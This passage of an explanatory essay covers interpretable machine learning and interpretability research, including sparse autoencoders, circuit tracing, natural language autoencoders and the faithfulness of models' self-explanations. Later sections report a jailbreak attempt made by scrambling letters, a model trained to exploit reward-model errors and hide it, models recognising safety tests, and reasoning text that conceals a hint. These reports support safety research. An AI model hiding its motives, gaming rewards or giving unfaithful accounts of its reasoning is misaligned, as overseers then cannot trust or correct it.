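The same borrower could get different reasons, or even different decisions, from two equally accurate models. Rudin and colleagues checked how much the FICO models relied on each feature by scrambling its values. Scrambling an outside estimate of the applicant's risk raised the boosted trees' loss by 18%, but the additive model's by only 1%. The additive model relied more on recent credit inquiries. A bank with an interpretable model can truthfully tell a borrower why that model refused her, but it shouldn't suggest that any accurate model would have done the same.

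### Why noise favours simple models

Two people of the same age with the same criminal record may have different futures because one finds a job and the other doesn't. No model that knows only their ages and records can be right about both. Researchers call this kind of unpredictability noise. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that it leads to simple models in four steps:

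1. Noise makes a model's measured error more variable. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases, and chance then flips 20% of the outcomes. The model is now wrong in 26%, and the variance of its errors, p(1 − p), rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. With more variance, a model that looks best on the training data is more likely to disappoint on new data.
3. An analyst who notices this in testing switches to a simpler class of models.
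4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models is good, so the analyst is more likely to find one that is simpler still.

The researchers proved parts of this under specific assumptions, such as yes-or-no outcomes. In 19 datasets, they also found that the fraction of good models shrank as models became more complicated. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

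Boner, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, worked out how strong the effect is in one case. Suppose chance flips each outcome with probability ρ (rho), which is less than one half. A model with error E on the original outcomes then has an average error of

E(1 − ρ) + (1 − E)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)E.

An algorithm that minimises this error plus λ × size can ignore the constant ρ. Dividing the rest by 1 − 2ρ shows that it is really minimising

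E + λ/(1 − 2ρ) × size.

So noise increases the effective penalty for complexity. If λ, the penalty for each rule, is 0.01 and chance flips a quarter of the outcomes, the effective penalty doubles to 0.02. When the researchers added noise to records of rearrests and loans, the best decision trees did get smaller. Slides by Boner and colleagues list eight such datasets on which trees with four to ten endpoints matched the accuracy of black boxes.

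The result applies when every outcome is equally likely to flip, when the algorithm counts every mistake equally, however bad, and when it minimises the average over many possible patterns of noise. It also requires a penalty on complexity. If λ is zero, dividing it by 1 − 2ρ leaves it at zero, and the same model is best with or without noise. Complicated patterns are therefore harder to find in noisy data, but the formula doesn't show that they are absent, and with enough data an analyst can use a lower λ and look for them. In a 2024 talk, *The Marriage of Noise and Simplicity*, Rudin said that in many cases adding complexity "simply cannot work". That is plausible for a few thousand court records, but less so for a lender with a hundred million loans.

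### Images

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) grants that very complicated neural networks dominate computer vision and language processing. She attributes this to the lack of noise in these fields. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a more complicated model can keep improving until it is nearly always right. But a court can't know in advance who will find a job, however complicated its model is.

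For images, Rudin's alternative is a prototype network. This is a neural network with an extra layer that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images, called prototypes. To identify a sparrow, it might match the bird's head to one prototype and its throat to another. The score for each species is a weighted sum:

score = weight 1 × similarity to prototype 1 + weight 2 × similarity to prototype 2 + …

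The network uses these comparisons to reach its answer, so they aren't an explanation that another method produced afterwards. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on, though harder to train.

But the earlier layers, which compute how similar two image parts are, are still an ordinary neural network. A doctor could see that the system matched a patch of a scan to a patch from an earlier cancer case without knowing whether it was responding to the tissue or to a mark left by the scanner. She would at least know which two patches to compare. Only the last part of a prototype network's computation is readable, so calling the whole network interpretable would overstate what the doctor can check.

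### Tables of data

Tabular data, such as loan records in rows and columns, is the harder test for Rudin because she expects simple models to do as well as complicated ones there. *TabArena* (2025) compares methods on 51 tabular datasets and ranks them with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. When it appeared, the explainable boosting machine, an additive model that can also include effects of pairs of features, was rated 1292 after it was tuned and several versions were combined. The leader, a neural network tuned and combined in the same way, was rated 1569. On the usual Elo scale, this gap means the leader does better on about five datasets out of six.

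Elo ratings count wins but not their size, so TabArena also reports how much lower the error is with the best method for each dataset than with a given method. On average, the best method's error was 14.4% lower than the additive model's and 6.4% lower than the overall leader's. If the additive model's error on a dataset were 0.20, the best method's would be about 0.17. That reduction might be worth a lot of money to a large lender.

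Black boxes have improved since then. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance, usually on a huge number of tables. It can then make predictions for a new table without changing its weights, as *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) describes. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that one such model, released in May, outperformed every other method on TabArena by a significant margin. By September, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the top ten consisted entirely of tabular foundation models and automated systems that tune and combine other models.

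Rudin maintained her position in the August 2026 interview. She told Scallan that for loan decisions, criminal risk and many healthcare problems it is "just not true" that black boxes must be more accurate, and that her group had proved this "under very general conditions" when there is noise. Her claim about accuracy in these areas is compatible with the benchmark, which averages over many subjects and may include few datasets as noisy as rearrest records. But "very general conditions" is too strong, given the assumptions in the theorems. The benchmark results are also evidence against assuming that an additive model will match the best black box on any given tabular dataset.

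These results don't show that interpretable models in general are so far behind. The 2026 paper's list includes only two interpretable methods, logistic regression and the additive model, and no optimised rule lists or small optimised trees. The datasets are also fixed, with test rows that resemble the training rows, so the comparison leaves out what happened in New York, where engineers read the model and corrected the data. Rudin argues that such corrections often matter more than small differences between algorithms. This is a reasonable reply, but a bank that used it would have to show that its staff read the model and find mistakes.

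### Whether people catch more mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested something close to this with 3,800 people. They showed participants models that made the same predictions but differed in how many features they used and whether people could see how they worked. Participants who saw a clear model with few features were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. People who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

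This is a serious problem for Rudin's argument, which relies on people being able to check and correct a model. A court can't assume that judges will spot bad predictions just because they can read the model's rules.

However, the experiments tested whether people could correct individual predictions, which is only one use of a readable model. The engineers in New York were looking for faults in the system as a whole, and they had the expertise to compare the model with what they knew about the grid. A defendant who suspects an error in her form needs to recalculate her own score, and the experiments suggest that a short, clear model would help her do that. The results are a reason to test whether judges or doctors make better decisions with a particular model before relying on their oversight as a safeguard.

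### Cost and trade secrets

Interpretable models can be expensive to build. Finding a good one may be a hard computing problem, someone who knows the field has to decide which features make sense, and many organisations have no analysts with the right training. Rudin replies that in high-stakes decisions, a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time. This argument is convincing when one model will affect thousands of prisoners, but a small clinic may still have nobody who can build a model and would then need a published one it can use.

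Trade secrets are a harder problem, and Rudin says she sees no solution except through policy. A company can charge for each COMPAS score, but it is hard to see who would pay for three rules that fit on an index card. A company that sells a black box also may not suffer when the model fails. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed ratings from BreezoMeter that described the air quality as good while people were finding ash on their cars. Because the model was proprietary, outsiders couldn't find out what had gone wrong. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then releasing it to the public, and she expects universities and charities to be interested.

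Companies also say that people would game a public model. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that someone who raises her credit score also becomes a better credit risk. This works when the score rewards paying off debts. It works less well for detecting fraud, because a thief who learns that the bank flags payments over £500 can steal £600 undetected by making two payments of £300.

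### Language models

Nobody has built an interpretable model that can do what a large language model does. The small language models that OpenAI made easier to trace are far less capable than the leading ones, and even they remain largely unexplained.

Language also raises a difficulty for the theory about noise. Rudin counts language processing among the problems without noise, which makes sense for a task such as recognising an article's topic. But developers train language models to predict the next token, and many different words could follow "She opened the". This outcome is very noisy, yet models with billions of parameters predict it much better than small ones. They can because they learn from enormous amounts of text, which fits the point that noise limits complexity most when data are scarce.

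Rudin's conclusion can still hold despite this, because it allows black boxes that have a special justification. A hospital that wants a language model to summarise doctors' notes can fairly say that no interpretable model would do the job, but that doesn't justify letting the same model decide who gets a bed. The hospital could use the model to extract each patient's age, blood pressure and test results, have a nurse check them against the notes, and then apply a public scorecard. The model would remain opaque, but people could check its output before it affected anyone.

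### Two proposals for regulators

Rudin proposes that the law forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box in such a case could count as a form of false advertising. She expects the ban would rule out proprietary models for predicting rearrest and possibly some credit scores, but warns that applying it too broadly could drive companies away from useful work.

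Enforcing it would mean deciding what counts as interpretable and how close two accuracies must be to count as equal. A company might also say that it had looked for an interpretable model and found none, and a regulator couldn't easily tell whether it had tried. CORELS helps somewhat because it can prove that no other rule list made from a given set of conditions does better on the training data than the one it found. So for rule lists, at least, a company couldn't justify using a black box by pointing to a half-hearted search. But CORELS can't rule out that a good scorecard exists, or a good rule list built from better features.

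Her weaker proposal would allow black boxes but require any organisation that introduces one to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. A bank might have to disclose that its neural network predicts defaults with 74% accuracy and its best scorecard with 73%. Regulators and customers could then ask whether one percentage point justifies a model that nobody can read. The bank would have a reason to build a poor scorecard to make its network look good, although Rudin notes that the bank would risk criticism if someone else built a better one. Outsiders could build a better one only if they had suitable data, so the rule would work best if the bank also had to let independent researchers test models on its records.

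## Interpretability tools: how they work and how much they explain

Large language models have no interpretable substitute, so anyone who wants to know how one works has to study it after training. Researchers do this with interpretability tools, which they use to break a network's activity into parts and label the parts. They then change some parts to see whether the output changes as they would expect from the labels.

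### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders search for the directions along which a network stores its features, if the disputed superposition hypothesis is right. Each one takes in x, the list of activations at one place in the language model, and passes it through two layers. Each unit in the first layer calculates how strongly one candidate feature is present:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The second layer tries to rebuild the activations. It gives each feature a direction dᵢ and adds the directions up in proportion to the features' strengths:

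x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …).

The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a penalty for every active feature, which pushes the autoencoder to use only a few at a time. The penalty includes ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, because otherwise the autoencoder could halve the penalty without changing the rebuilt activations, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

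In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, feature A had the direction (1, 0) and feature B had (−0.5, 0.87), both of length 1. When A and B are both fully active, the neurons hold (0.5, 0.87). If λ is 0.2, an autoencoder that has learned A and B can rebuild these values exactly, with a penalty of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 in the loss. But (0.5, 0.87) also has length 1, so an autoencoder with a spare unit could learn it as a single feature and reduce the penalty to 0.2. If A and B often occur together, training may therefore produce a feature for the combination, even though the network stored A and B separately. Researchers hope that the shortest description of the activations is also the one the network uses, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

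The features have no labels when training ends. To label one, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and describes what they have in common.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. One feature activated on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When Anthropic amplified this feature, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

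The researchers also looked for features that affect a particular answer. They gave the model a text in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", and compared the completions "sad" and "happy". Then they set each active feature to zero in turn. The largest effects came from a feature that fires when somebody wants to be alone and one that fires on expressions of sadness.

### How many features there are to find

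Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The billion is a guess, but it would put the share found at about 3%. The true figure may be lower, because Templeton and colleagues report that 65% of the units in their largest autoencoder never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves about 12 million working features, or roughly 1% of a billion.

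Researchers have not found features for every concept a model can use. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to lack a feature. The researchers estimate that finding a separate feature for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would take an autoencoder with about a billion working features.

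The autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, where 0% is no better than always guessing the average and 100% is perfect. So the features left out up to 35% of the variance, and the researchers studied only one layer in the middle of the model.

It may not make sense to ask what share of the features researchers have found. The smallest autoencoder had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, all more specific than the original one. If features keep splitting as the autoencoder grows, the network may have no fixed number of features.

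### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a check similar to the one that exposed faulty saliency maps. They replaced the parameters of language models, ranging in size from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the randomised models. A language model then wrote descriptions of the autoencoders' features, and the researchers tested whether the same model could use each description to recognise the tokens that made the feature fire.

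In the largest model, descriptions of features from the random versions scored about as well as those from the trained version. In the smaller models, the random versions did somewhat worse. The test could still detect nonsense, since scores fell almost to chance when the researchers fed the model fresh random noise for every token.

One explanation Heap and colleagues suggest is that the text itself has the structure autoencoders look for, since most words are absent from most sentences. A random network turns "bridge" into the same meaningless list of numbers whenever the word appears, so an autoencoder can learn to recognise that list. The label "fires on the word *bridge*" is then correct, but it describes the text, not anything the network learned.

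A good average score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the parts of a network's reasoning. The features found in trained models may still be real, though. Features in the random networks tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens and, unlike those in the trained network, did not become more abstract in later layers. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fires on pictures as well as words and changes what the model writes, whereas a random network has no sensible output for a feature to change.

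### Tracing one answer: Dallas, Texas, Austin

A list of features doesn't show how the model gets from one feature to the next. Anthropic's researchers developed circuit tracing for this purpose. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's four steps in detail.

1. **Build a replacement model.** The researchers train a set of features to stand in for the model's neurons. These features learn to predict what the neurons will put out from what they take in. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest set had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.
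2. **Fit it to one prompt.** The replacement is imperfect, so for the prompt under study the researchers add whatever corrections make its numbers match the original's. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine what information moves between words.
3. **Draw an attribution graph.** The graph links the words of the prompt, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs. The strength of a link is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between the two. If a "Texas" feature were active at 2 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature were 0.3, it would contribute 0.6. The researchers then drop the parts that matter least and put features with similar meanings into groups by hand.
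4. **Test the graph on the original model.** The graph describes the replacement, which might reach the same answer in another way. So the researchers suppress or boost groups of features in the original and check whether the effects match.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state that Dallas is in, and it supplied "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the state's capital, or it might have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in training.

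In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. These combined with features for "capital" to favour the answer "Austin". There was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The researchers then changed the original model:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the "Dallas" group | The "Texas" group weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "capital" group | The "say a capital" group weakens, but "Texas" hardly changes |
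| Suppress the "say a capital" group | The model gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last test is the most convincing. The researchers used California features from a separate prompt about Oakland and left the word "Dallas" in place. Memorising the sentence about Dallas would not explain the answer "Sacramento". Arora and colleagues' experiment on neurons in Llama also found a step through Texas, which adds some independent support.

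Someone who asked why the model said "Austin" could get a true but partial answer: the model represented Dallas as being in Texas and looked up the capital of Texas. The answer is partial because the model also used a shortcut.

The tests have weaknesses too. To suppress a group, the researchers set its features to a negative multiple of their normal values, a bigger change than switching them off. Ameisen and colleagues add that they usually try an intervention at several layers and use the one with the largest effect. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the direction of a feature's effect on the answer than of its size in ordinary use. One strength is that the researchers labelled and grouped the features before they measured the results.

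### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, and the cases they published come from that successful quarter. Even in those cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how closely the replacement matches the original. Its reconstruction error was 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku and about 11.5% on a much smaller 18-layer model. On the smaller model, the replacement running without corrections chose the same next token as the original about half the time. The researchers had left out prompts on which the original was more than 80% confident, so the replacement would presumably have done better on ordinary text.

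With the corrections, the two models' outputs match exactly on the prompt under study, but the models can still compute them differently. To test for this, the researchers made the same change in both models. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew from layer to layer.

Some failures have a known cause. The researchers copied the attention patterns, so the graphs couldn't explain those patterns. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it chose B because a feature marked B as correct, but not how the model arrived at 1945. A July 2025 method listed on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* adds attention to the graphs, so this gap has narrowed.

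Another failure is more worrying for safety because it involved the kind of unusual input that developers most want explained. The researchers scrambled the letters in a request for password-stealing software to try to get it past the model's safeguards. The model refused, but the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from because nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words consisted of corrections, which nobody can interpret. They had trained the replacement on ordinary text, so it probably worked poorly on text this strange.

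Labels can also be too broad. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. A feature that someone had labelled "say *during*" after reading a few examples would have represented something narrower.

Outsiders have been able to try the method since May 2025, when Anthropic released free software for making the graphs on open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and Goodfire. This work makes it less likely that the results depend on something peculiar to Claude or to one team.

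### Turning activations into sentences

A graph with hundreds of parts takes an expert a long time to read. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool that produces ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, learns to turn a list of activations into a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the paragraphs and learns to turn them back into activations. If h is the original list and z is the text, training minimises the average of

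‖h − reconstructor(z)‖².

This is the first half of the sparse autoencoder's loss, with a text in place of a set of features. A text that leaves out something important usually gives a poor reconstruction, so training pushes the verbalizer to include it.

The formula does not require the text to be readable or true. In some early experiments, the verbalizer drifted into gibberish that the reconstructor could still decode. The researchers therefore begin by training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, which gives them a readable style. The summaries alone let the reconstructor recover about 30–40% of the variance, and further training raises this to 60–80%. To check for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in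 the meaning of the words.

The tool's best success involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's texts kept mentioning Russian long before the model replied, and before anything in the conversation obviously suggested it. The researchers guessed that somebody had translated the questions in some training examples into English and left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is strong evidence because the tool led to a prediction that people could check without it.

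But the texts also contain false statements. For a poem about a rabbit, the verbalizer generated the false statement that the prompt included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Anyone with the prompt can catch this error, but nobody can look up whether a statement about what the model is planning is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more reliable than details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred over several neighbouring tokens.

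More training might not solve this, since the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat as the reconstructions improved. A false statement can still help the reconstructor. The text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the prompt never mentioned, but the name still conveyed that the subject was Korean history. The researchers found that deleting false but relevant statements damaged the reconstruction more than deleting irrelevant ones.

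The verbalizer is also a large language model, and nobody can fully explain how it works. Its description of the activations might include something it inferred that isn't in them. A sparse autoencoder does much simpler arithmetic, which leaves less room for this kind of error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the verbalizer's texts to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses with other methods.

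Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used this approach to examine whether models recognise safety tests without saying so. The tool's texts suggested that Claude recognised a test on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. When the researchers rewrote test questions to look more realistic, the rate stayed the same or fell, as it should if the tool measures recognition. The percentages are not reliable as absolute figures, though, because in a simulation where the model could blackmail an engineer, the tool found signs of recognition less often than the model stated it outright in its written reasoning.

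### The search for a planted flaw

The best test of these tools is whether they help people find something they didn't know was there. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden flaw and challenged other researchers to find it.

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The researchers first trained their model on invented documents about an Oxford study that supposedly listed 52 errors all reward models make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these errors and conceal that it was doing so, which gave it dozens of odd habits that all had the same explanation.

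Four teams investigated the model without knowing what its flaw was. Three found it, using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and cleverly designed prompts. The fourth team failed. It could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data. This result supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

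Later experiments used AI systems as auditors, which can repeat the game many times without remembering the answer. These experiments show how much earlier successes depended on the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents as the flawed model, but failed with one trained on other text. The autoencoder may have helped largely by finding documents that pointed to the flaw. A developer who doesn't know about a flaw can't be sure that any such documents exist.

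In the 2026 version, the researchers trained their tools only on general text. Without access to the training data, auditors with natural language autoencoders found the hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts. Auditors without the autoencoders, including some with other interpretability tools, succeeded less than 3% of the time. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the verbalizer described this as exploiting a known error in reward models.

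Raising the auditors' success rate from under 3% to 12–15% is a real improvement on a hard task, but they still failed at least 85% of the time. The tool helped them find the reason behind the odd habits, but not significantly more of the habits themselves. When auditors could search just the documents from the first stage of training, they often found the invented study almost at once, and the new tool gave them no advantage.

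A test on one planted flaw can't show how well the tools would work on others. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a copy of the flawed model so that outside researchers could test their methods on it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as excessive deference to users. But researchers planted all of these flaws, and a flaw that develops by itself in training might be easier or harder to find.

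### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

A developer who wants to say that a model is safe needs more than a tool that sometimes finds flaws. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden motive, and an audit catches 15 of them and never raises a false alarm. Of the 985 models that pass, 85 still have the motive, or 8.6%. The risk before the audit was 10%, so passing is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

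Repeating the audit helps only if different attempts miss different things. If the motive leaves no trace that the verbalizer can put into words, a hundred audits with the same tool will all miss it. Similarly, a missing feature in an autoencoder doesn't show that the model lacks the corresponding ability. The autoencoder that lacked features for 40% of London's boroughs could also lack one for deception, even if the model can deceive.

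As of 2026, researchers can sometimes show that a dangerous mechanism is present, but verifying that none exists remains largely unsolved. The statement "We looked for signs of deception and found none" can be honest if it comes with a measure of how often the method finds deception that researchers have planted, but it is a much weaker claim than "The model is not deceptive."

### Limits in principle

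Some limits might remain even with better tools. One is the difficulty of finding the smallest circuit, the smallest set of parts of a network that can produce a given behaviour on its own. Researchers want the smallest circuit because it is the shortest explanation, but trying every combination soon becomes impossible as the number of parts grows. Twenty neurons have about a million possible subsets, and sixty have about 10^18.

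In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham prove that several versions of this search are NP-hard. This means no known method is fast on every network, and most computer scientists believe none exists. For some versions, even finding a circuit guaranteed to be close to the smallest is hard.

These worst-case results show that any fast method would fail on some networks, but not that trained language models are among them. People often solve such problems in practice because real cases have structure that a program can exploit. CORELS, for example, had billions of possible rule lists to consider and finished in under a minute. The same paper proves that a fast method can achieve a more modest goal, which is to find a circuit that works and contains at least one part it can't do without. Such a circuit may be far from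 the smallest, so researchers who find one should call it "a circuit" for the behaviour, not "the circuit".

Another limit is that several explanations may fit the same network equally well. The small network that outputs 1 when exactly one input is on computes h1 − 2·h2. One reading is that it checks whether at least one input is on, then cancels the answer if both are. Another is that it adds the inputs in binary, with h1 as the total, h2 as the carry, and the output as the last digit (0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 1 + 1 = 10). Both readings match every neuron on all four inputs, but they would lead people to expect different outputs from a similar network with three inputs. When all three are on, exactly-one detection gives 0, while the last binary digit of three is 1.

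Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by listing every candidate explanation for small networks trained on logical tasks. They found that different circuits in one network could reproduce its behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that different algorithms could match the same activations. Many explanations can therefore fit one model, much as many models fit one dataset in a Rashomon set.

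It is unclear how far this carries over to large models. Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, and a network that has to do thousands of things might have fewer possible explanations than one that does a single logical task. More than one explanation can also be useful. Someone who only wants to know what the small network will do with two inputs can use either reading. The choice matters when the explanations disagree about an untested case, and the way to resolve that is to test it. Until then, a developer can honestly say that an explanation fits the evidence, but not that it is the only one that does.

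### Do experts need these tools?

Amodei argues that people need to look inside AI models, at least the most powerful ones, mainly because a model might learn to deceive people, and a deceptive model's behaviour is poor evidence of what it will do later. He compares relying on that behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan, which would reveal a wide range of problems whatever the model says. In April 2025 he wrote that he would bet strongly on this within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed for "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

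Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that alignment, which concerns a model's goals, "cannot be fully established without interpretability". But they also describe growing concern that the field has had little practical effect. In one benchmark they cite, instructing a model or training it further often changed its behaviour more successfully than interpretability methods did.

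In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the mechanistic approach is mistaken. They think a system as complex as a large language model probably can't be reduced to an explanation short enough for a person to understand, and that years of work have produced little of practical use. They would start instead with large-scale patterns in a network's activity that correspond to things people care about, such as honesty, and learn to monitor and control those, much as scientists predict the weather without following each molecule.

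This is a good argument against trying to explain everything from the bottom up, but a weaker one against looking inside the network at all, since the proposed alternative also uses its activations. The Dallas experiment is somewhere in between, because it leaves out most of the model's parts but still explains something about one answer.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples. They made autoencoders a lower priority, and later that year gave up trying to explain whole networks. They now choose problems on which they can measure progress and try the simplest method first. A developer can use a probe to flag requests that look harmful without learning what the model will do with them, which may be enough for a safety filter.

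Whether experts need interpretability tools depends on what they want to understand. Without such tools, they can find out how often a model makes mistakes by testing it, and they can understand a scorecard by reading it. They may also find the cause of a strange behaviour in the training data, as with the invented Oxford study. But to claim to know how a network reached an answer, they need evidence of what happened inside it. Inputs and outputs alone could not have shown whether the model identified Texas as an intermediate step, because a model that had memorised the answer would also have said "Austin". This kind of understanding therefore requires some way of examining and changing the network's internal activity, though not necessarily any of the tools that exist now.

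### Forecasts

Anthropic's 2027 goal is to detect most problems, which might not require fully explaining anything, so the team's recent move away from full understanding doesn't mean it has abandoned that goal. But a success rate of 12–15% on one planted flaw is far from reliable detection, even allowing for how hard that flaw was to find.

In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Only about 20% of those who answered one question thought it more likely than not that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. This meant that the AI would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way people could understand.

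They answered before circuit tracing and natural language autoencoders existed, and might be more hopeful now. They were also considering a harder standard than Amodei's. Anthropic could meet its goal with a tool that helps its own engineers detect most of a model's faults, even if a borrower whose bank used that model still could not learn why she was denied a loan.

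## Can a language model explain itself?

Anyone who uses a chatbot can ask it why it gave an answer, and it will usually supply a reason. If these reasons were faithful, meaning that they matched what the model computes, people could learn how it reached an answer without tracing its circuits. There are three kinds of self-explanation, and they need different tests:

- Reasoning text, or a chain of thought, comes before the answer and becomes part of the model's input, so it can help produce the answer.
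- An explanation given afterwards can't have helped produce the answer, because the answer already exists.
- A report on internal states is a claim about what the network is representing, such as which concept is active in it.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to see how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the answer and led to a feature for sums near 92. The other handled only the last digit and led from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to "ends in 5". Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so a good enough estimate and the last digit together give 95.

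The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. Its answer described the method schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. That doesn't match the paths the researchers had traced. They had found the same features whether the sum was given on its own or as a question in words, so the wording doesn't account for the mismatch.

The researchers also checked the last-digit feature. It was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year 1995. When they replaced it with a feature for adding 9 and 9, the model's answer changed to 1998, as expected from the label.

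Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the sums directly. In pre-training, a model lowers its loss by predicting "carried the 1" where a person explaining a sum would write it, and by predicting 95 after "36 + 59 =", however it computes the answer. The loss does not measure whether the explanation matches the computation in the model's activations, so training can improve both abilities without making the explanations accurate.

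The explanation was still partly right, since the last digit did come from 6 and 9. It also proves that 95 is correct, which may be all the user wants to know. But proof that a decision was correct isn't enough for a borrower, who wants to know what affected it.

People misdescribe their own thinking too. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly swap the option someone chose for one they rejected, and many people then give reasons for a choice they never made. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) compares the addition case with such findings, but says that the evidence for this parallel in language models is still thin.

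### Reasoning text and hidden hints

A model's written reasoning can be faithful to its computation on one problem and not on the next. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the square root of 0.64 and could see it compute the square root of 64, which matched its written reasoning. They also asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the true value is about 0.755. The graph of its computation showed that it had got 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, its reasoning led to those instead.

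Tracing each answer takes hours, so most researchers use a faster test. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and they check whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this test in 2023. They found that hints such as an expert's supposed opinion changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning.

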